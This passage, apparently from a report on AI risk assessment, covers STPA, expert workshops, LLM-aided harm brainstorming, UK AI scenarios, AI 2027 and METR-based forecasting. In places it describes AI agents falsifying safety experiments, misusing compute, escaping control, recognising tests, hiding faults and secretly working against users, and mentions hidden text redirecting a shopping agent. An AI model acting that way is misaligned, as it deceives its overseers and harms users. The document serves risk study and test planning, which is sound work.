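3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The staff's main command is to restore the earlier version. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the four ways in which a command can be unsafe, following the method's handbook. Here, staff might not give the command at all. They might give it when it does harm, perhaps because the earlier version has a security flaw. They might give it too late. Or they might stop too soon and leave some users with the flattering version.
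4. **Ask how each could happen.** The command might come too late because thumbs-up ratings hid the problem, because unhappy users simply left, or because the person who could approve it was away for the weekend.

The team now has a list of specific weaknesses in how people and software control the system, and it can write a requirement to address each one. None of the explanations in step 4 requires a broken component. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise says of AI systems generally that a hazard can arise even when each one operates exactly as its developers trained it. It also warns that timing errors may be especially hard to overcome, because people and AI systems work at very different speeds.

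Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They decided against fault trees, partly because control over such an agent might be lost gradually, with no single event to start the tree from. In one unsafe control action they identified, a safety team's command to stop an agent arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger at once but waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

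The delay in that example is realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe reviewing their agents' work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in the company's software. Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to examine what developers publish about their safety rules. They found a named controller who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but no named controller who could reduce it. A list of dangerous capabilities would not include that gap, because the gap concerns the company and not the model.

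It is less clear how much weight these findings deserve. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and have not confirmed that the hazards occur anywhere. They did not rank the hazards because they lacked data on how often anything goes wrong, and they accept that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure. Koessler and Schuett report that STPA's inventors claim it finds more causes of accidents than other methods do, but inventors tend to favor their own methods.

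### Threatcasting and expert workshops

In threatcasting, people imagine a harmful event about ten years ahead and work back from it. They start with material on technology, culture and economics, interviews with experts, and a little science fiction. They describe a future attack, then ask what would have had to happen first, what signs would have appeared along the way, and what somebody could do now to prevent the attack or recover from it. Asking these questions is called "backcasting", and it produces a list of actions and indicators.

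The Army Cyber Institute's *A Widening Attack Plain* reports on a workshop in August 2016, where 25 people from government, the armed forces, universities and industry spent two days imagining the threats of 2026. The participants expected attackers to feed false data to automated systems and to exploit whatever those systems had been built to do efficiently. They also imagined criminals or a state using AI to detect when an unrelated protest hack had left a system open, and then entering it themselves.

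The first idea has held up, because hidden text that redirects a shopping agent is false data fed to an automated system. But the workshop's threats are so broad that it is hard to say what would have shown them to be wrong. The story about the protest hack is more useful because a security team could check whether it would notice a second intruder during a noisy first attack.

More recently, the Safe AI Forum held a two-day workshop on AI agents that take over the work of developing AI. The 20 participants came from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the group generally agreed on how the risks could arise, on two thresholds and on four recommendations.

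The group identified two main dangers. One is that companies hand most of their research to agents and can no longer see what those agents are doing. The agents might then falsify safety experiments or use the company's computers for unapproved projects. The other is that AI improves too fast for governments and safety teams to keep up, while stolen or escaped systems keep improving elsewhere.

Each danger has a threshold. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By the first threshold, the group wants developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they train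 and test their systems, and to be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. By the second, it wants them to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft.

The first threshold is clever threat ideation because it turns a vague worry about "automation" into a comparison that a manager could attempt. The second is less settled, since Clymer and colleagues call the routes to rapid improvement speculative and propose no specific metric for it. They describe both thresholds as aids to communication, not triggers for action.

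Agreement among 20 people after two days together is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants hear one another's views, and ideas that only one person holds tend to be dropped. The paper gives the group's conclusions but not the ideas the group rejected, which might have been the most interesting part for someone looking for neglected threats.

### Letting a language model suggest harms

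Wang and colleagues' tool, Farsight, works while someone writes instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, who could be affected and how they could be harmed. The user can edit these suggestions and add more.

The need for such a tool seems real. Before building it, the researchers interviewed ten people who write such instructions. Three of the four with experience in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the six without that experience did.

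Wang and colleagues tested whether Farsight teaches people to find harms on their own. They randomly assigned 14 of the 42 participants to each of three aids: the full Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a written guide assembled from existing materials. Participants first listed the harms of the email summariser unaided, then used their aid on a classifier that detects toxic text, and finally worked unaided on an article summariser.

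| Aid | Average change in harms found unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Practice alone probably doesn't explain them, because people with the written guide had the same practice and did not improve. After using Farsight, more participants also began their search with a person and a purpose, and they thought more about people who never use the product.

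Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of about the same quality, but their evidence for this is weak. Seven raters, who didn't know which aid a participant had used, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and the average ratings did not change significantly. But the raters agreed little with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so quality could have risen or fallen without anyone noticing. Four of the raters also co-wrote the paper. The final test took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted beyond it.

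Later work has moved from lists of harms to whole analyses. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the app and 145 losses those groups could suffer. The model then listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. Merging similar hazards under human supervision left 50. One that they say they would not have anticipated was that the app might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

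Merging reduced the number of hazards by about 96 per cent, so the limit is now the patience of whoever reads the list. Hong and colleagues explored remedies for only three of the 50, and they presented a worked example but no user study. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models, one to propose ways control could fail and another to group the proposals. They warn that this may skew which possibilities people consider and does not guarantee a complete list.

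Their warning applies to Farsight too. The harms a model generates resemble those in its training data, so companies using similar models may miss similar harms. The brainstorming research suggests having people write their own lists first and then using the model to add to them.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a well-known exercise in threat ideation that followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. They looked about five years ahead, so their work can now be checked against what happened.

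| Threat in the 2018 report | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Software writes tailored phishing messages | Common |
| Criminals imitate a person's voice | In 2019, thieves reportedly used an imitation of an executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company |
| Software automates hacking | In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations |
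| Faked recordings mislead voters | In January 2024, calls imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary |
| Software runs influence campaigns | In May 2024, OpenAI reported five covert campaigns that had used its models, with little sign that they had reached large audiences |
| Terrorists use drones that find their own targets | Armies use such drones in Ukraine, but there is little sign of terrorists doing so |
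| A cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry | No well-known case |

Most of the digital and political threats have occurred, but most of the physical ones have not, at least in the form that Brundage and colleagues described. This fits the London crime workshop's results, where the prediction about faked media has also held up better than the one about driverless cars used as weapons. Software spreads at almost no cost, whereas an attacker has to obtain a robot and get it to the target.

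The report deserves credit for bringing these threats to policymakers' attention early, but its successes are less impressive as predictions. Researchers had already demonstrated automated phishing on Twitter in 2016. The report gave no probabilities, and several of the clearest examples came after the five-year period it covered.

Its omissions may be more instructive. The passages on faked video dealt largely with politics, yet by 2023 Koessler and Schuett were listing pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent among the harms that AI was already causing. The title also excluded harm caused without malice, as did the London group's focus on crime. In the grid, the list of actors therefore had no entry for cases where nobody had bad intentions.

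### Publishing a list of threats

Defenders can use a good threat model to decide what to fix, but attackers may also use it to decide what to try. The risk depends mostly on how detailed the model is. Stating that criminals could misuse a payment agent adds little risk, because almost everyone already knows it. Including the exact wording that makes a particular agent reveal when staff check an account would help an attacker more.

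Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow tie diagram. It puts an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safeguards in between. This makes a missing safeguard easy to see, including for anyone who steals the diagram. They therefore advise companies to protect some of these diagrams very well.

Groups limit the danger in several ways. Clymer and colleagues describe each kind of sabotage in a sentence or two, without saying how an agent would carry it out. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept their scenarios abstract. For facts such as how much of an agent's activity a company monitors and how fast staff respond to an alert, they also propose giving the public totals or redacted figures and showing everything to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

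Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't correct a threat model they never see, and a small company may not learn of a danger that a large one found years earlier. Openness works in cybersecurity, where defenders share a public catalogue of attack methods called MITRE ATT&CK. But that catalogue mostly records what attackers already do, so publishing it helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a threat that nobody has yet carried out may teach attackers something new. The team with the care-home example could therefore publish its one-sentence threat model straight away, send the exact wording to the agent's developer, and hold back the details until the developer has fixed the problem.

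## Combining uncertainties into scenarios

A threat model describes one path to harm. The amount of damage also depends on conditions outside that path, such as who can download the AI system and how well its targets defend themselves. A scenario combines these conditions so that a team can see which of them must be true at the same time before a threat matters.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios for 2030. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI has the same abilities. It writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity, though people still have to step in occasionally. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with attackers, so cyberattacks are common but do limited damage. In Open Frontier, anyone can download a model almost as good as the best and remove its safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

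A hacking evaluation would give the same score in both scenarios. To tell them apart, a tester would also have to find out how easily users can remove the model's safeguards and how quickly defenders with the same model can fix the flaws it finds.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, produced its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They worked quickly because the results had to feed into the AI Safety Summit that November. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method, which combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. This means splitting a problem into separate questions, listing possible answers to each, and ruling out answers that can't go together. The grid for the shopping agent worked in much the same way, except that the office's headings describe the world around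 a product instead of the product itself.

The team first listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups. For each group, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight | An early general intelligence sets its own goals and improves itself |
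| Access | Big technology companies control the models | Start-ups and open-source developers run their own |
| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with the technology | Safeguards lag behind |
| Use | AI is part of many daily routines | AI is less common in daily life |
| Global cooperation | Countries align their rules | Countries go separate ways, with more conflict |

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office admits two outcomes per uncertainty is unrealistically few, but it needed a number that people could work with.

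The next step was to check which pairs of outcomes could occur together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so a full check takes 40 judgements. That is more than the 32 possible scenarios, but each judgement is much easier because it involves two outcomes rather than a whole world. If two outcomes can't occur together, all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios that contain both can be ruled out, however the other three uncertainties turn out.

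Later judgements usually remove fewer, because they overlap with earlier ones. The three pairs in this table are invented examples.

| Pair ruled out | Combinations containing it | Newly removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32 |
| Lower capability with higher use | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Weaker safety with higher use | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Higher capability with higher cooperation | 8 | 6 | 14 |

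Three judgements have removed more than half the possible futures. The office's own check left 13. Its experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely. Writers turned these into narratives and scored each one from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, which restored some of the detail lost in the two-way choices.

This method saves work by ruling out combinations that seem implausible, but its main danger is that some of them could still happen. The experts consulted in 2023 thought low use fitted best with weak safety, because people and businesses are unlikely to trust systems they have safety concerns about. None of their five final scenarios combined a low safety score with high use. But people can use an unsafe system without knowing that anything is wrong, as many did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. By 2026 the office had written a scenario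 in which people rely heavily on an AI system that is secretly working against them. A team that had firmly ruled out "weaker safety with higher use" would have discarded that scenario.

A cautious team would therefore remove only contradictory pairs and keep unusual ones. The office kept at least one unusual pair. Its experts thought very capable AI fitted best with tight control by large companies, but its five final scenarios included Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which open-source developers make the breakthrough.

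### The 2026 update

The office published its second set in June 2026. It worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Staff from the institute joined the project team and the workshops.

The institute also studied how much freedom people give AI systems, which model tests usually miss. It examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let AI systems take consequential actions such as transferring assets, whereas earlier ones had mostly let them read and analyse data.

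The office kept most of its framework but made several changes after peer review:

- It separated labour displacement from use, because a single score had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. This made six uncertainties.
- It moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from access to capability, which they affect more directly.
- It renamed safety "security", use "adoption", and geopolitics "global cooperation", to make the meaning of each clearer.

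It then defined the two ends of a five-point scale for each uncertainty and rewrote all five scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
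| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, but the scenario itself has 3.)

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios show why the new uncertainty was worth adding. AI is equally capable in both, and businesses adopt it widely. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole jobs and unemployment reaches recession levels.

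Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will leave large gaps. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an access score above 3, so the set contains no world in which the strongest models are also open to everyone. This gap matters a good deal for safety testing. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario used to cover it, but the office merged that scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped. In Take-Off, however, notable developers have stopped releasing downloadable models. The same report estimates that an open model now matches a closed one after about three months, so it seems strange to leave this possibility out.

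The Government Office for Science acknowledges several limitations of its scenarios. They generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though law, culture or limited access could prevent this. Shortages of energy and computing power may matter more than the scenarios suggest, and social effects such as loneliness are mentioned only briefly. The office also warns against extrapolating from any single measure of progress, such as METR's time horizons, which track the length of software tasks that AI can finish. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them.

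### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that scenarios are for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and where more data or calculation cannot resolve the uncertainty. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a companion paper from the Government Office for Science published in October 2023, had already called quantitative forecasting a limited tool. Such forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, and may miss what happens when people combine several AI systems. The paper's experts expected the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, anywhere from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive.

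Another, simpler reason is that the office does not treat its five scenarios as mutually exclusive. It says the real future will mix them or move from one to another. Their probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100 per cent, and nobody could say for certain in 2030 which one had happened.

Even so, the office does make forecasts. It says in its findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase, that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and that systems will likely be more autonomous by 2030. These forecasts are harder to score because they have no numbers.

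### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

The first set included "turning points" for 2025, so some of it can be checked. The table also includes three expectations for 2030 that can already be checked against events.

| Written in 2023 | Expected | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors abandon AI, causing a brief financial crisis | 2025 | Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200 per cent in 2025, and the new scenarios move the market correction to 2028 |
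| Authoritarian states sell capable AI services worldwide at competitive prices | 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that had cost far less to train than Western rivals, and China now leads in downloadable models |
| A new model architecture eases fears that progress is slowing | 2025 | Progress continued, but largely because developers trained models to reason before answering |
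| In the least capable scenario, only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents | 2030 | The office describes AI systems as already highly autonomous |
| In one scenario, evaluators can't tell whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test | 2030 | Apollo Research had this problem with Claude 4.6 |
| People meet their social needs through AI and become less sociable | Possible by 2030, but not likely | Even in Slow Burn, the new scenario with the least adoption, many young people depend on AI companions |

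These six were chosen because they are easy to check, so they can't be used to estimate how often the office was right. They do suggest that it was better at imagining events than at judging how soon they would happen. Events from two different scenarios also happened together. Cheap Chinese models were part of a scenario with only moderate progress, and evaluators' doubts were part of one with very rapid progress.

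The entry about evaluators is the most valuable for testing because it gave developers a specific reason to distrust good results, well before the problem became serious. The office introduced the idea to officials who had probably never heard of it, though the idea wasn't new. Its October 2023 paper cites existing research on whether models might distinguish testing from deployment. The office could have shared the idea more widely. A shorter account of the scenarios appeared in 2023, but the full version, finished in January 2024, came out only in April 2025, when the dates of some events it imagined for 2025 had already passed.

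The biggest correction is at the bottom of the capability scale. In the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggled with complex reasoning and good-quality video. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI completes technical tasks faster than an experienced person. A score of 1 now represents more capable AI than it did before, so comparing the old and new scores directly is misleading. For example, the 2023 scenario AI "Wild West" scored 3 for capability and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, even though Open Frontier's AI is clearly stronger.

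At the top, rapid self-improvement moved from a list of radical "wildcards" into one of the five main scenarios. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the nearest earlier equivalent of Take-Off, had a safety score of 4, which the office cut to 1 when it merged the two dangerous scenarios. The earlier scenario was arguably more useful for thinking about tests, because it described a system that had passed every agreed check while experts still doubted the checks.

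In 2023 the office left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts thought that would take government action. In 2026 it added one, Augmented Growth, for balance. Including a favourable scenario should also help identify threats, since people may give an AI system more control when everything seems to be going well. In Augmented Growth, many workers can no longer do their jobs properly when the AI fails.

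### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and follows one imaginary American company almost month by month. The company's AI agents take over more and more of its research, progress accelerates, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

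Because the story gives dates and numbers, readers can check whether its predictions were wrong. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025. The best models released that August scored about 75 per cent.

Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would take about 35 months, until about March 2028. That is only a rough guide, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research, and a delay at the start would also postpone the acceleration.

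The scenario's writers deserve credit for checking their predictions, which few scenario writers do. But they graded their own work, and descriptive predictions are easy to grade generously. A scenario that is right about 2025 can still be wrong about 2027, because the early chapters mostly extend trends that existed when they were written. The claims that matter most for safety, about AI deceiving its developers and speeding up its own improvement, come later.

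### Believable and improbable

The vividness of *AI 2027* is both a strength and a problem, because added detail can make a story seem more likely even though it requires more things to happen. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations during 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were roughly three times as high, although an invasion plus a break cannot be more probable than a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The combined story seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

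Scenarios invite this mistake. Take-Off specifies an outcome for all six uncertainties. Suppose that each outcome had a 70 per cent chance, given that the ones before it had occurred. The chance of all six would be

$$0.7^6\approx 0.12$$

and every further detail in the narrative would lower it. The office's public workshops in 2023 offer a hint of how readers respond. The 32 participants found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and some felt that it had already begun. Nobody asked them for probabilities, so this doesn't prove that they committed the fallacy, but it is the reaction one would expect from a good story.

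The usual reply is that scenarios are for testing plans, so their probability hardly matters, and this is largely true. A company that rehearses withdrawing a faulty model will learn whether it can do so within an hour, even if the fault, the date and the country in the exercise are invented. A rehearsal might have shown OpenAI beforehand what would slow its return to the earlier GPT-4o. The rehearsal is useful as long as some fault eventually occurs, which is far more probable than the particular story.

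The reply is weaker when preparation takes a lot of money or time, because somebody then has to choose which futures to prepare for. The Department of Health and Social Care made such a choice when it adapted the 2026 scenarios, treating highly capable AI as a given and keeping only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgement about likelihood. It also removes Open Frontier, the scenario in which attackers generally outpace defenders, even though hospitals are an obvious target for such attackers.

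I think the best compromise is to put probabilities only on the few conditions that would change a decision, not on the whole scenario. Giving Take-Off a 12 per cent chance helps nobody, but a team deciding whether to test models with their safeguards removed could use a forecast such as "There is a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, a downloadable model will match the best closed model of three months earlier."

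### Using a scenario to design tests

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to write risk scenarios, so more test designers will have to work from them. Scenarios are most useful to them for setting test conditions. Open Frontier suggests testing a downloadable model after someone has trained away its safeguards, since some users will do that. It also suggests letting several copies of the model work together for several weeks, because the attackers in Open Frontier have both the time and the copies.

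Other scenarios suggest tests that need people as well as a model. In Transformation Economy, managers supervise teams of agents but overrule them less and less, which testing the model alone would not measure. A tester could ask 50 employees to review an agent's work for two months, plant an error every few days, and see whether the employees catch fewer errors in week eight than in week one.

The AI in Take-Off hides its faults so well that every fix appears to work. A developer who has corrected a model should therefore test it again in situations not used for the correction.

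A designer can't get a test's pass mark from a scenario. Transformation Economy, for example, doesn't show whether missing one planted error in ten is acceptable or disastrous. A designer also shouldn't copy its dates or treat its level of harm as an estimate, particularly when the writers have deliberately left out government action. A threat missing from all five scenarios may still be serious, since the office doesn't claim to have covered everything.

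The Government Office for Science also tells readers to ask how they would know which future was approaching, and what they would have to measure. One good measure is the delay between closed models and equivalent open ones, which is about three months now and around 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario. A team could check it every quarter. If it stays near three months, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in spring could be in a model anyone can modify by summer, so the test for it has to be ready before then.

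## Forecasting which threats come first, and when

A team that has scanned for risks, generated threats and written scenarios will have more candidate threats than it can test. Forecasts help it decide which tests to build first, because a test is most useful if it is ready before a model can do what the test measures. The team needs to forecast the lead time, which is the time from when someone recognises a threat to when a model could carry it out. It also needs to know its building time, which is how long it takes to write the test, try it on people and check the scoring.

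A team should start on the threat that leaves it the least time to spare, which isn't always the one that arrives first. Suppose that in 16 months a shopping agent might be able to forge a convincing invoice, and in 20 months it might lull the staff who check its work into approving anything. A test for forged invoices takes 3 months to build, but a study of the staff takes 18. The team has 13 months to spare on the test and only 2 on the study, so it should start with the study.

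### Counting doublings

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the lead time is

$$t=d\times\log_2\left(\frac{h^*}{h_0}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the doubling time, $h_0$ is the present level and $h^*$ is the level at which the team becomes concerned. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels.

The best-known values of $d$ come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent time horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. Many people now use a round figure of four months.

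Take a model with a horizon of 1 hour and a threat that needs 16 hours of skilled work. Going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours takes four doublings. If the test takes nine months to build, the team has this long before it must start:

| Doubling time | Lead time | Time left after nine months of building |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 356 days, or about 12 months | About 3 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 7 months |
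| 196 days | 784 days, or about 26 months | About 17 months |

For a threat that needs only 4 hours of work, the lead time at 89 days is about six months, so the team is already three months late.

Nine months is a realistic time for building new test tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. On 20 November, about nine months later, it published results that included longer tasks.

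Errors in $d$ shift the forecast date more than errors in $h^*$. If a team sets the level of concern at 16 hours when it should be 32, its date is off by one doubling, which is a few months. If it uses a doubling time of 196 days when the true figure is 89, its date is off by more than a year. The level of concern also depends on how reliable the model has to be. A model that succeeds one time in ten may already be dangerous in the hands of someone who can keep trying, and for that kind of threat the 50 per cent horizon gives a date that is too late.

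Recent models show how much the choice of doubling time matters. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold rise, or just over four doublings, in 14 months. At a doubling time of 196 days, the same rise would have taken 27 months. At 89 days it would have taken about 12 months, but the closer match is not strong evidence for the 89-day figure, because METR calculated it partly from models released during the same period.

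### Problems with the starting point

METR can no longer measure the best models very precisely. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. Lee reports that METR's staff have warned against reading too much into the figure, and that one of them, David Rein, called it "extremely noisy". In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some new models late or not at all.

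The estimate of a model's time horizon matters a lot for planning. Suppose a threat needs 160 hours of work, about a month of a person's time, and the horizon doubles every four months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours, the lead time is 20 months. If it is 66 hours, the lead time is about 5 months, and a team that needs nine months to build the test should have started four months ago.

The formula also treats all doublings as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

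Progress sped up once models left the easy stretch. By Lee's figures, the horizon took 21 months to grow from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, doubling about every six months. It then doubled about every three and a half months until it reached 12 hours. If Fithian is right, the recent rise is even more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

METR's November update, which deals with some of these problems, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant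 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Critics had complained about this gap for some time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them automatically, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom have consequences. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added data from inside OpenAI. The length of real tasks that AI could finish there at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

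Naam's evidence deserves weight because it concerns real work, but it covers only a few months, and staff at an AI company may hand over different tasks as the tools improve. On the other hand, Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, published earlier in November, which claimed that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. If progress became twice as fast after the first two of four doublings, a lead time of 16 months would shrink to 12, and the time left after building the test would fall from seven months to three.

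A team can plan its tests without settling this argument. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once whether it worked, so hacking resembles METR's automatically scored tasks and the fast doubling times probably apply. Manipulating a lonely person over several weeks takes a lot of judgement, and nobody has a reliable doubling time for that. When it is unclear which doubling time applies, it makes sense to plan on the shorter one, because finishing a test a year early is a much smaller mistake than finishing it a year late.

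### Scoring people's forecasts

Many threats have no trend to extend, so the team has to ask people. It then needs to know whose answers to trust. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, a model passes a hacking test before July, and no developer withdraws a model that year.

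| Forecaster | Model passes the test (happened) | Developer withdraws a model (didn't happen) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Carla | 95% | 90% | (0.0025 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.406 |

Carla was closest on the first question but came last overall, because the score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50 per cent every time gives a score of 0.25, so anyone with a higher score would have done better by doing that.

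A team could also ask language models for probabilities. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), 12 models answered 31 questions about future events. Their combined forecasts were about as accurate as a human crowd's, but the models leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57 per cent, while only 14 of the 31 events (45 per cent) happened. A team that asks a model whether each of 50 threats will arrive next year should therefore expect too many alarms.

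### The biology forecasts

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the largest survey of how experts think language models might affect the risk of biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

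The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), 13 of them about what AI might be able to do. One concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on that test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times as high.

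Conditional questions are useful for ordering tests because they separate how soon an ability will arrive from how much it would matter. They also helped show which precautions were worth having. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

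Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025, so the forecast had given no warning.

The medians themselves suggest how surprised the experts should have been. Anyone who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and the risk if AI matches the virologists at 1.5 per cent, can give that condition a chance of at most 20 per cent, because 0.20 × 1.5 already accounts for the whole 0.3. (The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide.)

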